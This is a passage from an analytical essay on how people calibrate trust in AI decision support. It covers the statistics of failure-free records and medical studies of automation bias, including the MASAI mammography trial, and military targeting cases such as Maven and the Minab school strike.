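The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their new keyhole operations. The approximation works when there are more than about 30 cases.

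| Cases without a failure | Excludes failure rates above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The doctor's 50 good cases therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%. If only five of those patients were women under fifty, the record gives the doctor almost no evidence about the thirty-four-year-old with chest pain. Even 250 prescriptions without an error, the number Utah requires for each group of medicines, would be compatible with an error rate of 1 in 85. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them is a failure.

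One user can find out that a program is bad, but can hardly tell a good program from an excellent one. If a program fails in one case in ten, a doctor has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one failure in 50 cases. But among 100 doctors with 50 patients each, about 95 would see no failures from a program that errs once in 1,000 cases, and about 61 would see none from a program that errs once in 100. Most of those 61 would probably say, truthfully, that they had never seen it fail.

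The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If people detect only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). If half the failures go unnoticed, the hospital needs 6,000 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000. The cases must also be independent. Four hundred photographs of one convoy on one snowy morning are closer to a single test than to four hundred.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against treating the upper bound as the risk, because a cautious-looking figure can lead to bad decisions, and recommends using everything already known. Suppose silent running on 2,000 similar patients had turned up two serious errors, a rate of 0.1%. Adding the doctor's 50 clean cases changes the estimate to 0.098%. A doctor who took the upper bound of 6% as the risk might reject a very good program. This is a fair objection to careless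 use of the rule, but it strengthens the case for pooled records, since nearly all the information in the example comes from the 2,000 patients.

Sixty doctors with 50 cases each can pool them to get the 3,000 that none of them has alone. But pooling can hide a local problem. If the program failed in 5% of cases at one hospital with an unusual scanner, and never anywhere else, that hospital's 50 cases would add only two or three failures to the pool. The pooled failure rate would be below 1 in 1,000, while the rate at that hospital would be about 60 times higher. The record therefore has to include the site, the type of patient and the version of the program for each case.

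### How feedback goes wrong

Four decisions made with AI advice show how much the quality of feedback can vary. Sepsis, in the second row, is a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Decision | What people usually learn | What stays hidden | How the advice can distort the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after a flagged scan | Whether the tissue is cancerous, often within days | Cancers in patients the program didn't flag | A pathologist who knows about the flag may read borderline tissue differently |
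| Treatment after a sepsis alert | Whether the patient gets worse | Whether the patient would have got worse without treatment | Treatment can prevent what the alert predicted |
| Strike on a suspected launcher | Whether the weapon hit | What the vehicle was, if nobody can examine the wreck | The people assessing the strike may start from the program's label |
| Suspected launcher left alone | Often nothing, unless it fires | What the vehicle was | A label of "fuel truck" may end the surveillance that could have corrected it |

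Biopsy gives the best feedback of the four, but only for patients who have one. The tool in the base-rate table is used on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. With 90% sensitivity, it finds 90 cancers and misses 10. At 60% sensitivity, it would find 60 and miss 40. If the hospital biopsied only flagged patients, both versions would have no known misses. The missed cancers would surface months or years later, perhaps at another hospital and after several updates to the program.

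The typhoid physician's actions made his predictions come true. Sepsis alerts create the opposite problem, because a doctor who responds well to a correct alert makes it look false. *Is teaching a wicked game* describes Hogarth's comparison with weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather and so doesn't distort the feedback. If a patient recovers after antibiotics, the doctor can't tell whether the alert was false or the treatment saved the patient. Counting these recoveries as false alarms would make a useful system look bad, while crediting them to the alerts would make a useless one look good, much as the physicians in the second experiment credited a drug that did nothing.

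Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, as uncertain but regular enough for people to develop skill. But poker players see the result of every hand they play to the end, while a commander may see an explosion on a screen and never learn who was in the vehicle. If the analyst who assesses the strike can see the program's label, the analyst's agreement with it isn't independent evidence. The largest gap in feedback is about vehicles that weren't struck, because a program that misses half the launchers can have no recorded errors until one of those launchers fires.

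Even correct feedback on outcomes can teach the wrong lesson about a decision. A doctor who rightly recalls every woman with an 8.3% chance of cancer for further tests will see mostly false alarms. If the doctor judges each decision by its result, they will probably stop recalling these women.

Distrust can also keep people from learning that it is mistaken. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once hurt them and so never find out whether it has improved. An analyst who stops opening a program's labels after one embarrassing mistake gets no further evidence about the program. An analyst who trusts the program too much still encounters its errors, and some of them come to light.

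### Repairing the record

An audit sample deals with selective checking. The hospital picks some unflagged patients at random and gives them a further examination, read by someone who hasn't seen the program's output. The sample has to be large. With the screening tool above, 500 unflagged patients would contain on average about 0.6 missed cancers at 90% sensitivity and 2.2 at 60%, and chance could easily reverse that order. Among 3,000 patients the figures would be about 3 and 13, a big enough difference to tell the versions apart in most cases. An armed force could do something similar by keeping a sensor on a random selection of vehicles that its program had labelled harmless. But sensors are scarce, and commanders would be reluctant to use them on what appear to be fuel trucks.

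Planted test cases have a known answer, so people can get immediate feedback, including on their own reliance. Like training with failures, they teach people mostly about the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They also help people interpret a clean record. If doctors catch 80% of planted errors, we can estimate d in the formula above as 0.8, and the 3,000 cases become 3,750. The estimate will be too high if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which seems likely.

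Simulation can give people years of experience in an hour. Hogarth and Soyer had people watch the results of a simulated random process one after another, on problems that most people get wrong. Hogarth and colleagues report that participants then judged the probabilities quite accurately and with confidence. A hospital could have its doctors click through a thousand simulated patients to see how often a flag is wrong when cancer is rare. The doctors would learn what follows from the error rates the designers put in, so the exercise could correct their reasoning but couldn't show them that the real program is worse than its developers believe.

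Some decisions will never produce a clear result. For these, Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain. A premortem may bring doubts about a program into the open before a strike, although the answers are still opinions rather than objective feedback.

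Incident reporting is the usual way to pool rare failures, since an error that seems unique to one hospital may be the fifth of its kind nationally. But people can only report errors they recognise, and the physicians who believed in a useless drug would have had nothing to report. Reports also don't show how many times a program was used, so twenty incidents could mean that it is dangerous or just that it is popular. A hospital that encourages its staff to report will also look worse than one that doesn't. Incident reports are therefore good for discovering kinds of failure but poor for estimating how common they are.

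The definition of an incident also matters. The OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, records the study by Vinas and colleagues as an AI incident because the physicians' reliance "indirectly led to potential harm to patients' health". The patients were fictitious, and the researchers had deliberately made the labels wrong. Anyone who estimated how often medical AI harms people by counting the monitor's entries would therefore count this laboratory experiment as a case of harm.

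## How the three principles fare in medical decision support

Two kinds of medical study provide evidence on how the three principles work in practice. In vignette studies, clinicians judge written cases or stored images, so researchers know the right answers and can choose when the AI will be wrong. In studies of live care, clinicians use the AI on real patients, and researchers use the patients' later health to judge whether it helped. Reliance is easier to measure in vignette studies, but participants know that their mistakes won't hurt anyone.

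Most of this research can't show whether clinicians' trust is well calibrated. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121 reported positive results. Only 57 measured trust, and just six of those used a measure of calibration. Eleven of the 57 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Few studies judged the AI by what happened to patients. Among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, for example, four did.

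### Following wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells a sample needs for one kind of genetic test.

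In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of that line. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both are possible because an expert who moves from 50% to 24% when the truth is 30% gets closer to the truth but crosses to the wrong side of the line.

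The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI could mislead someone. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

Half the estimates had a ten-second limit. Wrong advice overturned right answers equally often with and without the limit, 19 times in 280, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that experts relied on the AI more when time was short, which would make its errors more harmful.

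Less experienced clinicians seem more vulnerable to wrong suggestions from AI. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. When they used it, they were right 62.5% of the time if its suggestion was right and 40.0% if it was wrong. Trainees made four decisions in total with a wrong suggestion and got all of them wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

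The 40.0% figure rests on ten decisions about two children, so a single different answer would have changed it by ten percentage points. Those two cases may also have been harder than the others. Clinicians who judged one of them without the software got only three of six decisions right. Across all the cases, accuracy was 57.1% with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right, so a colleague could not have used their confidence to spot the bad decisions.

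*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found a similar pattern among nine people reading brain scans for bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers who were shown false AI findings rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Long experience doesn't remove the risk, though, since most of Rosbach's experts had worked in the field for more than 15 years. Experience may also make clinicians too dismissive of AI advice. When the autism software was right, fully trained clinicians got 9 of 16 decisions right, while trainees got 11 of 16.

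### Discounting good advice

Trust can also be too low when a tool is new. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative test result. Some physicians saw a result from an AI tool, and others saw one from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the same result should have had the same effect on both.

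Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. The average change was 41% smaller after an AI result. About a third of those who saw AI results largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

They also misread what a negative AI result meant. A test with these properties is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 67%, while a negative one should lower it to 25%. Applying the average weights that physicians gave each result to this patient produces the following estimates:

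| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, they came close after positive results but were not reassured enough by negative ones. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

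Among physicians who used the AI, positive results had as much effect as positive dipstick results, but negative results had too little. Physicians could reasonably doubt that a new tool is as accurate as its developers say, but that doubt should weaken the effect of positive and negative results alike. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, because medical schools teach doctors that a negative dipstick helps rule out infection, and no such rule exists for the AI. If so, a hospital that announces a tool's sensitivity and specificity also needs to teach staff what each result means for a typical patient.

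In a second experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which made the dipstick largely redundant. They changed their estimates about as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent. Physicians who count the same evidence twice will be too confident when the AI and the dipstick agree, even if they know exactly how accurate each is.

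### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence from live care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara helped decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The counts below come from that paper, an earlier report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

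| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found, so there were almost no extra false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

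The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, doesn't prove that the AI prevented harm. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding the second kind leads to unnecessary treatment but still raises the share found at screening. Interval cancers are a better test of benefit, but the 12% drop in their rate was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

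Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about the extra cancers. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The next round of screening should help show whether the AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier. If it did, fewer should turn up in the AI-screened group.

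### How the workflow made reliance safer

The trial did not ask each radiologist to work out how far to trust the AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a workflow that settled much of this in advance:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
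2. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, which were available only for scores of 8 and above.
4. They had to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously false.
5. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The second step focused human attention on the women most likely to have cancer. In earlier studies of the same AI version, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, then out of every 1,000 women, the 100 with the highest scores had about 5.7 of the 6.4 cancers found, and the other 900 had about 0.7. A second reader was therefore far more likely to be useful in the high-scoring group. Radiologists didn't have to make this calculation or remember how a low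 base rate changes the meaning of a flag.

The workflow also limited the damage a wrong score could do. A low score could mean that a mammogram got one reader instead of two, but a radiologist still looked at every one. The recall rule protected against the opposite mistake, a radiologist dismissing a correct warning. It set a threshold for action in advance, much as the cost formula for cancer and missile strikes did, and let radiologists reject only the clearest false alarms.

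Reading before seeing the marks gave radiologists a chance to form their own view. But the overall risk score was visible from the start, and a radiologist who saw a score of 2 may have looked less carefully. The earlier studies also found that only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so only one radiologist would have read the exams for more than half the cancers that screening missed. The interval cancer rate is therefore an especially important check on this workflow.

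The trial compared whole workflows, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. It also didn't report how often radiologists followed wrong scores or marks. Their trust may have been badly calibrated, and the workflow may have compensated for it.

Other trials suggest that the results depend on how a clinic uses AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three prospective studies. Detection with AI was 29% higher in MASAI, 14% higher in a Korean study where single readers used AI, and 4% higher in ScreenTrustCAD when AI replaced one of two radiologists. The review advises against averaging these results because the studies were designed to answer different questions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's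 results, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first readings independent but saves no reading time.

### Introducing the AI in stages

The MASAI trial followed several steps of staged exposure. Researchers had tested the AI on past mammograms before the trial began. Once 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked whether AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they considered safe. It was finding 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

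That pass mark was lenient, because standard screening found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women over the same period and the AI group could have found almost 40% fewer and still passed. A limit set relative to the comparison group would have been stricter. The check also came after most of the women had enrolled, although the main result still needed two more years of follow-up.

The radiologists also gained independence in stages, as only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone. Before each session, every radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to work with or without AI, so they all kept practising without it. A hospital that used AI for every mammogram would lose this accidental practice, and its radiologists might lose some skill, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done.

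Some countries now use AI more widely in breast screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls stayed about the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was added, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement, but they suggest that the benefit can hold outside a trial.

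*Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI marks things for a doctor to look at. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* often cites training as a condition for success, but physicians in Qazi's study missed planted errors in written cases even after a 20-hour course.

### Feedback from later diagnoses

Medicine has an advantage because many diagnoses eventually get an independent check. In MASAI, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the cancers found at screening, and a cancer registry helped identify those that screening had missed. The researchers could therefore count errors among women who had not been recalled, which a hospital cannot do if it biopsies only flagged patients.

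This feedback is much more useful to a screening programme than to an individual radiologist. Sixteen radiologists took part in the trial, and the AI group had 82 interval cancers, or about five per radiologist. Earlier research suggests that only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Each radiologist would therefore have had one or two clear misses to learn from, often long after reading the image. That is too few to calibrate their trust in the AI, but the programme could compare its two groups and adjust the workflow.

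Faster feedback doesn't guarantee that clinicians will learn. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, judge AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They still accepted 66% of its recommendations, including half of the wrong ones. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session.

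The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and gave the incorrect ones lower trust ratings. But they often accepted the incorrect ones anyway. The first four recommendations were all correct, which may have led participants to trust the AI more than it deserved.

Longer experience may work better. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis in which radiologists who received feedback over time became more productive at reading lung scans and rejected the AI's information less often. Fewer rejections are an improvement only if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the radiologist.

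### Time, local data and liability

Checking AI advice takes time that clinicians often don't have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes work that measures of speed can miss, such as verifying outputs, settling disagreements and recording reasons. MASAI avoided some of this work by reducing the number of readings. A hospital that responded to the smaller workload by making its radiologists read faster could lose part of the benefit, since time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on AI advice.

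Hospitals also lack data on how well AI performs on their own patients. The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A clinic elsewhere can't assume it would get the same results, and it would struggle to check on its own. At the trial's rate, 10,000 screened women would have about 16 interval cancers, too few to reveal a 20% increase. Clinics would have to pool their records, as with the rare failures discussed in the previous section.

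Updates make this harder. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one, using past mammograms from Norway. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. That is probably an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader. The MASAI trial took almost five years from first enrolment to main results, so a hospital that waited for equally good evidence on every version would always be using an old version.

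Liability is also unclear. Thirteen papers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* hold that the clinician remains responsible, while two point out that developers, vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. Suppose the AI gives a mammogram a low score, the only radiologist who reads it sees nothing wrong, and the woman turns out to have a cancer that a second reader would have caught. The radiologist made the final decision, but the hospital chose to use only one reader because of the score from the developer's AI.

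Clearer rules might help, but they wouldn't necessarily make doctors use good advice. Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to individual staff, yet a third of the physicians in Huang's experiment largely ignored the AI. None of the physicians mentioned liability when explaining how they had used it.

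## How the three principles fare in military decision support

Armed forces use decision-support software to combine data from many sensors, suggest targets and draft intelligence reports. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision software to find people and vehicles in images and video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how an officer can now plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. The system can suggest targets and help choose munitions, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. With Maven, work that used to take hours or days takes minutes.

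Maven also saves labour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war.

Maven's accuracy is less impressive, at least in the public figures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. An officer who had heard only the 60% figure would have trusted Maven at least twice as much as it deserved in those conditions. The current version may be much better.

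### Cadets and civilians

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than people who knew a lot.

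Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft from a partly obscured picture. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. The results on advice below come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

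| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

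The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although the two groups reported almost the same trust in AI. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how easily wrong advice misled both groups, because about half the advice in those trials was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The adjusted figures avoid this problem. The real gap may be even wider, since only people who started with a right answer could be talked out of it. If practice accuracy is a rough guide, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

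The rates for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. They say they analyzed only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 1,592 trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easier trial with AI advice. In that case, anyone who started with the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting right advice. The 45% therefore probably overstates algorithm aversion by a lot, and the similarity between the groups is weak evidence about whether cadets use good advice any better than civilians do.

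The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for the tested advisers and 4.6% for the others, while the public barely distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets sensibly matched their trust to the capability described to them, but this didn't help them in this experiment because the tested advisers were right no more often than the others.

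Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but say they can't prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice accuracy and knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI also didn't predict who followed wrong advice, so a course on AI may not explain the difference. The surveys were three years apart, and neither could test for errors of omission. Above all, the cadets were students answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and more senior officers, but even that would leave out the pressures of combat.

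They also warn that well-calibrated individuals may not be enough. If an armed force's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. Iranian officials had said at least 175 people died before an Iranian prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in April.

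The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New York Times (2026), it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used that data to set the missiles' coordinates.

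At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

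The military had another chance to catch the error just before the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, says the military's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on some targets was out of date and needed rechecking. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

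Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, or one every 86 seconds. Nobody could check targets properly at that speed while the strikes were under way. But the military had known about the base for years. If checking a target took half an hour, 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour day. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. They had other work, but checking the list before the war doesn't look impossible.

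### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human mistake. They added that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Albergotti makes a stronger case for blaming people. His sources believed the base was on a list that staff had built over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. An internet search might have revealed the school, which appeared in a local business listing, and software that compares old and new satellite images might have spotted the new walls.

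A 1999 airstrike supports part of this argument, because it shows that outdated records can lead an armed force to bomb the wrong building even without AI. The CIA used old maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people.

Later reporting gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. These officials presumably knew more than those who spoke in March, when the inquiry had barely begun. But the headline goes too far, since overreliance on AI was one of four causes listed, and nobody outside the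 government can yet check how the review reached its conclusions.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the Pentagon responsible. Starting in 2022, it hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, partly because a study of more than 2,000 incidents had traced half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon eliminated those positions and scrapped the policies behind them. Crootof argues that the programme was meant to prevent exactly this kind of targeting mistake.

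The institutional explanation fits the reported facts best. People created the incorrect record, and faster software left less time for anyone to notice, but the military had a warning and people with authority chose to go ahead. How far AI is to blame depends on why they did so. If commanders skipped the check because they assumed Maven had already done it, that was automation bias. But the word "expediency" suggests that they skipped it to keep to a schedule. In that case they were more like the analyst with four hundred photographs, who used a label without believing it. Some officials do worry about automation bias, and The Decoder reports that people in the military describe it with the phrase "The computer said to do this".

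### Trust in a system and trust in a record

Minab shows that calibrated trust has to be specific. Knowing how accurately Maven recognises objects would not have helped a commander here, because the relevant fact was that one record was years old. The alerts about that record also came from software, and they were right. The commanders relied too much on the record and too little on the alerts, so telling them to be more sceptical of software in general could have made things worse.

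The commanders seem to have been free to bypass an alert because it was inconvenient. They needed a rule limiting when they could do so, as well as the alert itself. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, radiologists had to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

A strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi raises a similar problem. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on a book by Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the raid that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack in which two men died and a third lost his arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, and the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software worked as designed, because there was a vehicle, but the commander needed to know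 who was inside, which a vehicle detector can't determine.

CNN reported in September 2026 on false AI-assisted intelligence about a Chinese ship. Written intelligence can be harder to check than a label on an image. An analyst who doubts a label can look at the photograph again, but the reader of a finished report may not know which statements came from a model or what evidence supports them. The reader may then rely on trust in the agency instead of trust in the software, even if the agency earned its good reputation before it used AI.

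### Lavender and the errors commanders accept

Israel used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected combatants in Gaza, and accounts differ on where the danger lay. Early reports described officers who had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender generated. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and, citing a Washington Post investigation, suggest that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. They mention the disagreement only in a footnote and don't examine the evidence for the early reports, so the question remains unsettled.

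The two accounts call for different remedies. Officers with a few seconds per target need more time, or fewer targets. But if commanders had knowingly accepted, say, 80% confidence, the formula used earlier for missile strikes implies that their choice was reasonable only if striking the wrong person is no more than four times as bad as letting a combatant go. Officers could know exactly how accurate the system was, follow the rule faithfully and still be wrong about one person in five. Saving those people would take a stricter threshold rather than better calibration, and setting one is a moral and legal decision as much as a technical one.

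Both accounts could also be partly true, since a low threshold makes it easier to approve targets quickly.

### A trial run in Somalia

The US military introduced Maven gradually. According to Manson's reporting, it brought the software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, years before the war with Iran. But staged exposure is supposed to begin where mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. That may have made new software easier to try out there, but it also made Somalia a poor place to learn whether the software was safe.

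Shabibi finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived. This can't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used the software is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which matters because advocates of military AI often claim that it makes strikes more precise.

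Other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reports that President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. US strikes in Somalia rose from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, harm would still have risen by about a third. US officials attributed the extra strikes to more capable Somali forces. But Maven might also have contributed by finding more targets, in which case a comparison of harm per strike would miss part of its effect.

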